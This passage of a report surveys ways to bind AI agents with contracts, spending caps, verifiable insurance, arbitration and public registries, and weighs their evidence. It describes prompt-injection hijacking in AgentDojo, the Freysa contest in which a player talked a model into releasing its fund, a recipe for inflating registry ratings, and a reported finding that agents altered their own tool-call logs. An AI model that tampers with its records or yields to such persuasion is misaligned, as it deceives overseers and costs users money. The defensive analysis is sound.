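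Checking the proof is comparatively easy, even though writing it may be hard. The Airlock therefore needs no general method for deciding whether an action is safe, and the agent can get help with the proof from any other program. A wrong proof does no harm because the checker rejects it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The first theorem is that if the contract starts, its conditions hold at every moment until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This requires the first four assumptions in the table. The fifth and sixth extend the result from the Airlock's records to the world, and the seventh allows a single justification of the assumptions to cover all agents.

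| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| 1. The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets through a "proof" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| 2. The models cover everything the tools can do to the records | A booking raises the recorded total by more than its model allows |
| 3. The control steps start the contract correctly and keep its conditions true | The contract starts with 2,100 euros already committed |
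| 4. The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| 5. The records match the world | The record says 900 euros, but the hotel has charged 1,000 |
| 6. The conditions capture what the parties want | The contract does not require the flight and hotel dates to match |
| 7. The agent acts only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the passport and emails it |

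The guarantee applies to real payments only if the fifth and sixth assumptions hold. The record doesn't have to be exact, as long as the hotels never charge more than the recorded total. If that total also never exceeds 2,000 euros, the family never pays more than 2,000 euros. But what the hotels charge depends on them and the payment service, and no proof about the Airlock can guarantee their honesty.

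The rating is also only as reliable as its source. The parties agree on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its answer as final. The Airlock records the first answer, so the agent cannot repeat the query until it gets a better one. But a hotel could write a description that misleads the model, and the booking would satisfy the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean but left tests with agents to later work. They say such tests should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether the system completes useful work at a reasonable cost. They add that a test must report completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects everything would have no violations.

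Ciliberto and colleagues describe a blockchain as one way to make the payments, but the system can also use ordinary payments. The parties use remote attestation to confirm which program the Airlock runs, so the fourth assumption can depend on the same kind of hardware that researchers have recently broken. Moving the 300 euros to a smart contract would not remove this weakness if the contract paid out whenever it received the Airlock's signature.

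### The same limits on a server

The company could also enforce its cap of 500 dollars a day on an ordinary server. The server would hold the bank password or private key and receive payment requests from the agent. As long as the agent could use the password or key only through the server, an attacker who controlled the agent could still take no more than 1,500 dollars in three days.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes software of this kind. It applies eight checks, including spending limits, permitted recipients and a review of the first payment to anyone new, and passes doubtful requests to a person. Wang notes that the guarantee fails if the agent can call the signing function directly. The server must also store the budget records where the agent cannot write to them, or the agent could reset the day's total to zero. The design is meant to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions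 while blocking or sending to a person at most 5 percent of legitimate ones, and Wang proposes a way to test this.

*APEX* (2026) tested a spending policy on an agent that buys access to online services. The software checks the budget before it settles a payment and blocks any request that would exceed it, whether the purchase is useful or harmful. As a result, total spending fell by 150 dollars, or 27.3 percent, and only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded.

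If the company distrusts only its agent, a ledger adds little to a limit set on the company's server, but it becomes useful when someone distrusts the server itself. An administrator, or a hacker who breaks in, could raise the server's limit or use the key directly. With a smart account, they would need the owner's main key to get around the limit. An investor who worries about the company's agent can also read the limit in the contract, although she should check who can change it and how quickly. A bank can also enforce a limit that the company's administrator cannot bypass, but the investor would then have to rely on the bank.

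The ledger can also make a payment depend on the result of that payment, as in the trade for ether. This protects agents that trade on a ledger, where strangers can see a pending transaction and act before it goes through. It matters much less to someone paying a web-hosting bill from a bank account.

The checks on results added a median of about 41,000 gas in Ghosh's test, a rise of 46 percent. With ether at 2,500 dollars, that adds between 10 cents and 3 dollars to the fee, depending on how busy Ethereum is. One dollar is 0.2 percent of a 500-dollar payment but 20 percent of a 5-dollar one. *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure* reports that popular bundlers charge about 5 percent on top of the regular fee.

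ERC-4337 lets a sponsor pay a user's gas fees. *GasLiteAA* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make this sponsorship cheaper by moving the sponsor's rules and spending records from the ledger to a trusted execution environment (TEE). This saves gas, but the sponsor then has to trust the hardware.

A server is also faster. Ghosh's guard took about 0.16 seconds per decision, while an Ethereum transaction can wait up to 12 seconds for the next block. This difference matters little for a rule that imposes a 24-hour delay. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment if the owner discovers the misuse after the money has gone, but blockchain payments are normally final.

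Privacy is harder to fix. Anyone can read an ordinary smart account's rules and payments, so a thief can learn that payments of up to 200 dollars go through immediately, and competitors can see how much the company pays its suppliers. Algithami describes an alternative called threshold signing, in which several parties each hold a share of the key and jointly produce one ordinary signature. One party can be a policy service that refuses to sign if a payment breaks the rules. The rules then stay off the ledger and cost no gas, but the company has to trust the service to apply them and stay online.

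*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that regulated businesses use the wallet to enforce hard limits, such as spending caps and approved recipients, and off-chain software to make judgments, such as whether a supplier is suitable. A mistake by the software then cannot cost more than the hard limits allow.

### Actions outside the account

As with the loan contract, the limits on the company's account do not cover the agent's emails or its purchases with a credit card. Some crypto payments can also bypass the checks, because certain tokens accept a signed message, called a permit, that lets someone else withdraw them later. The agent's software creates the message off-chain, so a guard that checks only transactions never receives it. The owner therefore also has to control which messages the agent can sign.

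The Airlock covers more because email and documents can also go through its tools. But a rule about who may receive an email does not restrict its content, and the parties would need an expert to judge the text.

Limits also cannot make an agent do its job. If the agent never pays the hosting bill, the company's website goes offline even though the agent has not broken a rule. An attacker could cause the same problem by getting the agent to spend each day's 500 dollars at the exchange before the bill arrives. The account would then block the payment to the hosting company, as its rules require.

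## Controlled tests: reviewing outputs afterwards and paying for violations

A smart account can block a payment, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a customer database or emailing the wrong person. Several designs handle such harm by letting the agent act and compensating the victim afterwards. The agent's provider publishes a rule, locks money in a contract and keeps a record of the agent's actions. If the agent breaks the rule, the user reports it, somebody checks the record, and the contract pays.

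At present, a user who suffers such harm usually has to complain to the provider. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that the user may then need evidence from that same provider. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms also cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Hua and colleagues built and tested an alternative, Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI).

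### From a promise to a payout

Suppose a small company rents an agent to handle its email, and the provider promises that the agent will write only to people on a list.

1. The provider turns the promise into a program that reads a record of the agent's actions and returns "violated" or "satisfied". It registers hashes of the program and the list on the ledger, sets a payout of 0.1 ether and deposits a reserve of 1 ether. To change the rule, it has to register a new promise.
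2. The agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, records each tool call with its inputs, its result and any approval from the user. After each record, it signs a hash of everything so far and sends it to the company. It also posts hashes on the ledger from time to time.
3. The company notices an email to a stranger, files a claim and locks up a small bond. The contract sets aside 0.1 ether.
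4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the program.
5. If the result is "violated", the company receives 0.1 ether and gets its bond back. If it is "satisfied", the provider keeps the bond. If the record is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the company wins.

VAI includes programs for five kinds of rule: approval for destructive actions, the scope of an action, payments, recipients, and the number of actions. The tested version relies on an honest verifier, though a zero-knowledge proof could replace it.

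### How many violations the programs caught

Hua and colleagues tested VAI on three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and the researchers counted each successful attack as a violation. In τ³-bench, an agent serves airline or shop customers. In ClawsBench, an agent does office work in simulated services.

The last two benchmarks mostly check whether the agent completed its task, so an agent can pass while ignoring a rule such as "get the customer's confirmation first". The team therefore had three language models label 388 runs for policy violations and used the majority label. They also changed the harness for these two benchmarks to produce more structured records.

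| Benchmark | Model | Runs with violations | Caught, original records | Caught, structured records | False alarms, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not changed | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3-30B | 161 | 91.9% | not changed | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench | Qwen3-30B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 |
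| ClawsBench | GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| All | | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 |

The totals look good largely because AgentDojo supplies 427 of the 709 runs. Its attackers typically try to make the agent send them money or data, which is easy to catch with a list of permitted recipients. Excluding AgentDojo, the programs caught 18 percent of the runs with violations at first and 59 percent with structured records.

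A run counts as caught if the programs found any violation in it, even if the labellers saw a different one. On τ³-bench with the original records, the programs and the labellers found the same violation in 44 of 49 runs. The labels are less reliable for ClawsBench, where two people checked 30 runs and found five violations, only one of which the three models had also found.

### Evidence buried in conversation

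Most of the missed violations depended on something the customer or the agent wrote in ordinary language. Suppose a customer writes, "Yes, change the flight, but leave my bags as they are." A person can tell that she approved one change and ruled out another, but a program that compares a tool's inputs with a list of approvals cannot. A language model could interpret her message, but the payout would then depend on its interpretation.

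Hua and colleagues instead gave the τ³-bench agent a tool for requesting approval. The customer's answer became a structured record tied to one tool call, so the program could check whether the agent had made that call or a different one. These records helped the program catch violations in 136 runs. It still missed violations in 81 runs where it needed to check whether the agent had told the customer something that came from neither the customer nor a tool.

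The same problem caused false alarms. One AgentDojo user asked the agent to email hotel information to his wife and typed her address into the request. The program flagged the email because the address was not on the structured list. Fifteen of the 22 false alarms had this kind of cause, and the other seven came from ambiguous rules.

Each false alarm can cost the provider a payout. Suppose one session in 100 contains a violation and the overall rates in the table hold. Out of 10,000 sessions, the programs would flag about 80 of the 100 with violations and about 730 of the 9,900 without. If users filed a claim for every flag, about 90 percent of the payouts would go to users whose sessions contained no violation. The provider would probably withdraw the promises that produce false alarms.

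Some actions leave too little in the record for any program to judge. If an agent runs a shell command, VAI can check that the user approved that exact command, but not which files it deleted. VAI also cannot determine whether an article an agent published was defamatory.

### Who vouches for the log

Agents sometimes tamper with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, which investigated a hacking incident and found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. VAI's harness therefore keeps the record outside the agent's control, and the hashes reveal later changes.

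The team tested this with 16 claims on Base, a layer-2 network that settles on Ethereum. In two of them, the provider deleted a forbidden action before committing the record to the ledger. The user who had kept the signed hash won, and the user without one lost. The other 14 claims also ended as the rules required. To stop a provider from running an action without recording it, the harness signs an announcement before each tool call and waits for the user's software to store the announcement.

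Recording and signing took less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and ledger fees were less than a cent per session. Filing a claim cost about half a cent, and the verdict cost about 0.2 cents. But the payouts in this test were worth far less than a cent, so nobody had a financial reason to attack the system.

VAI also assumes that the provider has installed the recording software everywhere the agent can act. A provider could add a tool that bypasses the software, and the hashes would then protect an incomplete record.

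*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this by grading evidence according to who signed it. Its system, Recourse, pays automatically only if anyone can replay the action from public data or if an infrastructure provider, such as a database host, has signed the receipt. A receipt signed only by the agent's operator goes to arbitration. All the receipts from the paper's sandbox tests were of this weaker kind, because the operator controlled every machine.

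### When the escrow is smaller than the harm

Recourse starts with an attempt to repair the damage, for instance by restoring a backup, followed by payment for part of the remaining harm. The payment is the smallest of the remaining harm, the payout under the contract's formula, and the money in the bond.

One of the paper's examples sets a cap of 1,000 dollars per claim and a bond of 10,000 dollars. Suppose an agent under a contract with those terms deletes a company's customer records, causing 9,000 dollars of harm, and a backup undoes 4,000 dollars of it. The contract pays 1,000 of the remaining 5,000 dollars, and the company bears the other 4,000.

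Now suppose a faulty update makes the agent do the same to 15 customers on one day. Together, they are left with 75,000 dollars of harm after the repairs. Their capped claims total 15,000 dollars, but the bond holds only 10,000. If the contract pays claims in the order they were filed, as VAI does, ten customers get 1,000 dollars each and five wait for a deposit that may never come. The customers bear the remaining 65,000 dollars of the loss.

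Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation, where a bond of ten times the cap covered up to eight simultaneous failures but not 16. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that VAI's reserve has a further problem, because a provider that knows how to trigger a violation can do so in its own sessions and claim the reserve before the real victims do.

Across ten simulated series of database tasks with injected faults, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that reduction. The other 1,332 units were harm that never happened, because Recourse and the baseline allowed different actions to run.

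An ordinary company that held the same money under the same rules achieved an identical reduction. The ledger matters if that company might refuse to pay or lose the records. Each undisputed claim uses about 1.85 million gas on the ledger, which costs 167 dollars on Ethereum at the paper's assumed prices, or about 6 cents at the gas price measured on Base's test network. Both versions need someone to contest inflated claims, and losses in the simulation rose fivefold when nobody did.

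### Asking people to decide

A program cannot decide whether an agent's reply to a customer was rude, so Recourse can pass such claims to Kleros, a service that recruits paid jurors on Ethereum. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system for Solana, describes the procedure. People lock up Kleros's token as a stake in a court for a particular subject, and the system draws jurors from them at random. Larger stakes improve the odds of being drawn. Each juror first submits a hash of her vote and reveals the vote later, so others cannot copy it. The verdict with the most votes wins, and the jurors who chose it share the fees and the stakes of those who did not.

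Either side can appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three grows to seven and then 15. An attacker who controls 20 percent of the stake has about a 10 percent chance of a majority on the first panel, 3 percent on the second and 0.4 percent on the third. But appeals help an attacker who controls 60 percent, whose chance rises from 65 percent with three jurors to 79 percent with 15.

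Jurors earn money by agreeing with one another, whether or not they are right, so a juror who expects the others to side with the provider can vote the same way without opening the evidence. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) analyses such payments mathematically and identifies conditions under which jurors either vote at random or all favour the same side. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so it was only a conjecture that jurors would converge on the truth.

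UMA, another service, lets all holders of its crypto token vote. As in optimistic verification, an answer posted with a bond stands unless somebody disputes it within a set window, usually between two hours and two days. About 1.5 percent of answers go to a vote, which takes two to four days. Voting power depends on holdings and is concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets had 45.6 percent of the votes and the top 13 had more than 65 percent, enough to pass a decision. It also warns that smaller holders may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a wrong answer, because voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake.

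According to *Accord*, in March 2025 one participant with about a quarter of the voting power changed the result of a 7-million-dollar market on Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA. Ambiguous wording causes disputes even without a dominant voter. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than 200 million dollars in trading on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket with a shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed about whether that was a suit.

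### Panels of models

Language models are faster and cheaper than jurors. A contract could give the same evidence to several models and accept their verdict if enough of them agree.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had already settled. The best model agreed with the voters 89.6 percent of the time, and the worst 71.4 percent. These percentages measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. The models could also search the web, and the only safeguard against their using information published after the vote was an instruction not to.

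*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used better reference answers, because the regulated exchange Kalshi had settled the questions from named sources. Three models received the same search results for 1,189 questions. The best single model got 82.4 percent right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4 percent. If three models were each right 82 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time. The gain was much smaller because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69.

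Letting the models debate lowered their accuracy to about 76 percent, because a confident model with the wrong answer often persuaded the others. Checking whether the models agreed was more useful. When all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9 percent of the time, but this happened on only 47 percent of the questions. Kota suggests sending the rest to people.

Kota's models are now small or old, but better models still seem to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Jev, a cheaper kind of judge, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three higher-tier language models was the same wrong answer. The median of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of tasks.

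A provider that knows which models will judge its agent can also tune the agent to get high ratings from them, as Chan and colleagues did with the small model described earlier. Proving that every judge ran correctly would not prevent this, because a correctly run judge can still rate an output too highly.

### Answers ranked by peers

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, have the models judge one another's answers in pairs. Each computer in the network answers the question, then compares random pairs of other computers' answers and writes a short explanation for each choice. The system gives every answer i a quality score πᵢ and chooses the scores that best fit all the comparisons, using the formula

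P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An answer with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Computers that have judged accurately in the past get more weight, and the ledger stores each computer's reputation. In the basic version, the new reputation is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the latest accuracy. If α is 0.9, a computer with a reputation of 0.8 that gets half of its latest judgments right drops to 0.77.

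On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ranking chose the right answer 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote among the same models. The gain is probably because a model can sometimes recognise a good answer that it could not produce. But the system's developers reported this result themselves, and the questions had known answers. Ranking also identifies only the best answer on offer, so it still puts one first when every answer breaks the policy.

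To keep one person from running many fake judges, the system requires newcomers to stake their reputation and pass test questions, which takes computing time. But it measures a judge's performance partly by agreement with the consensus, so a judge who correctly rejects a popular mistake can lose influence.

### A public file on every agent

A user may also want to know how an agent has behaved for other people. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed an Ethereum standard with three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects its customers' ratings, and a third records independent checks of its work. To request a check, the agent posts a hash of the job and names a validator, which can be a person, a committee or a contract that verifies proofs. The validator replies with a number from 0 to 100. The standard leaves it to others to pay validators or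 punish them for false replies.

A contract could hold a customer's payment until the validator approves the work. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion suggested releasing the payment after a vote, after a trusted party reruns the job, on proof from a TEE, or by default if the customer does not object in time. The registry for such checks has lagged behind the standard's other two registries. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed use of it on the live networks they studied up to May 13, 2026.

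By then, the identity registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base had received more than 170,000 registrations. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description and at least one working service. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each network came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent.

The ratings are also easy to manipulate. The registry computes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker submits one rating of

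(n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has nine ratings that average 80, a single rating of 180 lifts its average to 90. Capping ratings at 100 would block this, but most agents have so few ratings that one extra rating of 100 would still lift the median agent above 90. Submitting that rating costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base. Under the standard, users should count only ratings from reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found no existing system for identifying such reviewers.

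They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups, because their accounts received their first funds from a common source. Strangers can also share a source, such as an exchange, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels in sequence, which looks automated.

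### Separate agents for rules, work and judgment

Ruan (2026) argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that agents misbehave partly because the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. The March 2026 proposal divides these powers. One branch writes the rules of each task into smart contracts, a second does the work inside TEEs, and a third checks the output before any release or irreversible step. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO". Eight types of contract connect the branches, including ones for verifying results and for guarding against misconduct.

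VAI already has a simple version of this division, in which the provider writes the promise, the agent acts and an outside verifier judges. Ruan's third branch goes further by checking before harm occurs. But if all three branches run on similar models, the judge may well repeat the worker's mistake, as Kota's panel did.

Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical international securities settlement but reports no test of whether it reduces violations. The paper cites measurements of the problem, such as a benchmark in which mixed attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. These measurements support the case for better safeguards, but they are not evidence that the safeguards Ruan proposes would work.

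### Whether a penalty changes the agent

A payout can cover a company's cost of restoring a database, but it cannot make a leaked passport secret again. Recourse therefore excludes leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputations, and leaves them to be handled by requiring approval before the action.

The prospect of paying might still make a provider more careful, but only if prevention costs less than the payouts it avoids. Suppose better testing costs 50,000 dollars a year and would prevent 20 violations, each of which does a customer 5,000 dollars of harm. If the provider pays 1,000 dollars per violation and users prove 80 percent of them, testing saves it only 16,000 dollars in payouts. The provider would do better to skip the testing, leaving customers 84,000 dollars worse off after the payouts. The stakes for false computations, discussed earlier, also fail to deter cheating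 when they are small relative to the gain from it.

A larger payout would change that calculation, but the provider might respond by promising less. It could drop a rule that its agent often breaks, or have the agent delete files with shell commands, whose effects VAI cannot check.

The penalty does not change the model's weights, so the model behaves differently only if the provider retrains it, rewrites its instructions or restricts its tools. Hua and colleagues measured how well their programs detected violations by models whose providers had no money at stake, and Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated the harm. Neither team compared the same agent's violations with and without a penalty, so their results do not show whether the threat of losing the escrow makes agents break fewer rules.

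## The record of deployed systems: contests, losses and failures

Researchers chose the attacks in the tests described so far, but in November 2024 the organisers of a game called Freysa let the public choose them and offered real money to anyone who succeeded.

### A prize fund guarded by a prompt

Freysa was a language model that controlled a prize fund. *agent by 0xfreysa*, SourcePulse's summary of the game's code, describes a public prompt that forbade the model to release the money. But the model had a tool that could send the whole fund to a player. Anyone could pay to send the model a message, and the game ended when someone persuaded it to use the tool.

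A message cost about 10 dollars at first, and the price rose as the game went on. Bitcoinist reported that 70 percent of each fee went into the prize and the developers kept the rest.

The Freysa AI agent refused 481 messages before the 482nd persuaded it to release 13.19 ether from the fund, worth about 47,000 dollars. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) counted 195 players. The last message cost between 444 and 449 dollars, depending on the source. The Decoder reported that fees had reached 4,500 dollars, but that was probably the maximum fee, which nobody paid.

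The payment system worked correctly. The model approved the payment, and the contract executed it because the prohibition was in the prompt and not in the contract. A zero-knowledge proof of the inference would not have prevented this, because it would only have verified that the right model had processed the right message and approved the payment.

The organisers could hardly have put the prohibition in the contract, since nobody could then have won. Someone who uses an agent to pay bills can put a spending limit in the contract. With a limit of 1 ether a day, the same mistake would have cost about 3,600 dollars on the first day, and the owner could have stopped any further payments.

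### How often the model gave in

One failure in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2 percent, but an attacker only has to succeed once. If a model fails on one message in 500, and the messages are independent, it has an even chance of failing within about 350 messages and a 90 percent chance within about 1,150.

A single success also gives only a rough estimate, since it is consistent with any rate between about one in 130 and one in 19,000. And the messages were not independent, because players could learn from earlier failures.

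The fees probably protected the fund for a while. At the end, a player paid about 449 dollars for a chance at 47,316 dollars, so an attempt was worth the money only if it had at least about a 1 percent chance of working. An agent that reads incoming email doesn't have this protection, because attackers can send it messages for free.

Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, is sceptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, but anyone could inspect this game's prompt and source code. The game is therefore good evidence that this prompt failed, but weaker evidence about today's models, which are two years newer. In Ghosh's trials this year, two Claude models ignored a false invoice but proposed sending money to a fake bridge.

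The 2024 game was the first of several rounds, which the organisers called acts. In a later one, players tried to get the model to say "I love you". Like the story-writing game on Solana, that round tested whether people can steer a model's output. To test a contract's rule, the organisers would have to run two funds with the same model and prompt, and put a payment limit in only one contract.

### Agents that lost real money

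In March 2025 the maintainer of aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets, reported that an attacker had got into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued instructions to send money. Because the attacker didn't need to persuade the agent, a model that was harder to fool would not have prevented the attack.

In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own crypto token, sent its whole holding of the token to a stranger who had asked it for a small gift on social media. Its creator blamed a crash that had wiped the agent's memory of what the wallet held. Press reports valued the tokens at $250,000 or more, but few people wanted to buy them, and the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000.

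The table adds the betting dispute on Polymarket described earlier, in which the contract paid out on a disputed answer from its oracle.

| Case | Date | Amount | What failed | Would a cap have limited the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | about $47,000 | The model, which had permission to send everything | Yes, but the game needed a full payout |
| aixbt | March 2025 | about $106,000 | Access to the operator's dashboard | Yes, if nobody could change the cap from the dashboard |
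| Polymarket | March 2025 | $7 million market | The oracle, where one participant had a quarter of the votes | Only a cap on the size of the market |
| Lobstar Wilde | February 2026 | $250,000 or more on paper | The agent's memory and its permissions | Yes, if the cap covered that token |

The condition in the last row is easy to miss. Suppose an owner caps payments in a dollar-pegged token at 500 dollars a day. The cap doesn't restrict other tokens in the wallet unless the contract counts them too. A single dollar cap covering every token would need an oracle to supply prices, and the prices of thinly traded tokens are unreliable. A simpler rule is to let the agent send only listed tokens, with a separate limit for each.

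In three of the four cases, the agent or its operator had permission to send far more than the task required. The cases don't show how common such losses are, because people heard about them for particular reasons, such as Freysa being a public contest and Lobstar Wilde's mistake making a good story.

### The missing denominator

To calculate an incident rate, we would need to know how many agents have wallets, how much money they control and how many payments they make. If ten agents lost their money in a year, the rate would be 1 percent among 1,000 agents and 0.001 percent among a million.

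There seems to be no reliable count of agents that control money. The ERC-8004 registries are a poor substitute because few of the registered agents have a working service, and even those may not control any money. Allen and colleagues write that crypto "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", which suggests that few agents make serious payments so far.

A ledger also omits most of the attacks that its rules stopped, because honest bundlers drop forbidden operations before they reach the chain. A blocked theft may therefore appear only in a company's private logs, whereas a successful one stays on the public record permanently. The ledger records successful payments too, but they look the same whether a person or an agent made them.

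Wallet companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing the number of agents with active session keys, the amount of money those keys give access to, and the number of payments the rules refused. Many of the refused payments would be legitimate, so someone would have to review a random sample to estimate how many would have done harm.

### When the enforcing code fails

A limit in a smart contract is itself a program and can have bugs. Algithami describes billions of dollars in irreversible losses from flawed contracts. Most of these thefts had nothing to do with AI, but an AI agent's smart account runs on the same kind of code.

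In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO's contract, but a rule in the same contract meant that the stolen money was held in a new contract for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it. The delay gave Ethereum's community time to argue, write new software and change the ledger's history in July. Without it, the thief might have sold the money to people who knew nothing about the attack, and taking it back would have hurt them.

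Rescues like this depend on politics. In November 2017 a user accidentally took control of code shared by hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity, and then destroyed it, which froze more than 500,000 ether in the wallets. The case for a rescue looked strong because nobody had stolen anything and the owners were known, but Ethereum's community never agreed on one, and the ether is still locked.

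A smaller group can act faster. In May 2025 an attacker used a flaw in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui ledger, to take about 220 million dollars. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the attacker's accounts, which froze about 160 million dollars of it. They then voted to return the frozen money, and a change to the ledger's software moved it without the attacker's signature.

Cetus's customers were surely glad of this, but the same validators could, in principle, freeze an honest lender's account or undo a payment that an agent's owner regretted. Anyone relying on a ledger to hold an AI developer to a promise therefore needs to know how many validators it would take to release the developer from it, and who could pressure them.

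A spending cap on the agent's account gives little protection against a flaw in another contract. Suppose our small company's agent has moved 10,000 dollars into an exchange, a little each day, always within its cap. A thief who empties the exchange takes all 10,000 dollars. The owner would also need a limit on the total the agent can leave in any one contract.

### When the ledger stops

A ledger can't enforce rules when it isn't running. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other ledgers have had repeated ones. Solana, for instance, stopped for about five hours in February 2024.

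An outage doesn't undermine a simple spending cap, because the agent can't spend anything while the ledger is down. Rules with deadlines are more vulnerable. A contract that uses optimistic verification may measure its challenge window by the clock. If the ledger stops for most of that window, an honest checker may have only minutes left when the ledger restarts. An owner who has 24 hours to cancel a large payment faces the same problem. Designers can reduce the risk by counting blocks instead of hours, since no blocks appear during an outage, or by extending every deadline afterward.

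An outage can also cause an agent to breach a contract. If the agent has to repay a loan by noon and the ledger stops at eleven, the contract may later treat the loan as in default and take the agent's stake.

### AI models that find flaws

Finding a flaw in a contract used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI models can now do much of this work, which changes how long a flawed contract is likely to survive.

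In December 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a test on copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them. Some models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had exploited after the newest models' training data ended. Three models found attacks on these later contracts that would have taken $4.6 million.

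The researchers also ran the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in simulation. Running one of the models over the whole set cost 3,476 dollars, or about 1.22 dollars per contract. A thief can afford to check contracts at that price, including ones that no human expert would bother to read.

Progress since then has been quick. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a test based on flaws found in professional audits. OpenAI's newest coding model at the time exploited 72 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for a model released six months earlier. Both studies predate today's best models, which would probably do better.

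Developers can use the same models to check a contract before they put money in it, which may well help defenders more than attackers when the contract is new. But many old contracts can't be changed, a property that was meant to be their main advantage, so developers can't repair the flaws a model finds in them. They can only warn users to take their money out, and thieves can learn from the warning where to look for a flaw.

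The tests do not show how many thefts AI has already caused. Thieves have no reason to disclose their tools, and a transaction looks the same whether or not they used AI.

### Why every rule depends on signatures

A bug affects one contract at a time, but a weakness in a ledger's signatures could affect every contract on that ledger, because signatures are the only way to verify who sent a contract an instruction.

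If an attacker could work out private keys from public ones, he could steal from the company whose agent can spend 500 dollars a day. With the agent's session key, he could spend up to that limit, as if he had taken over the agent. With the owner's key, he could raise the limit to 20,000 dollars and then empty the account. The contract would carry out both orders even if its code had no errors.

The attack would also compromise whatever else the rules rely on. With an oracle's key, the attacker could falsely report that a borrower had repaid a loan. With the keys of enough validators, he could approve conflicting versions of the ledger, and the protocol might then slash the stakes of validators who had done nothing wrong. Requiring three signatures instead of one would not help if he could forge all three.

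Commitments would survive, since they rely on hash functions, not signatures. A hash of a model's weights would still identify the model, but the contract might accept an order to replace that hash with another.

The owner of a smart account could move to a stronger signature scheme before the rest of the ledger did, because the account's own code decides what counts as a valid signature. An ordinary Ethereum account accepts only one type. Switching would not protect an account linked to a contract under EIP-7702, because the original key keeps full control, and it would not protect anyone if the validators' signatures failed.

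### The discoveries of December 2026

That possibility became more pressing on December 2, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

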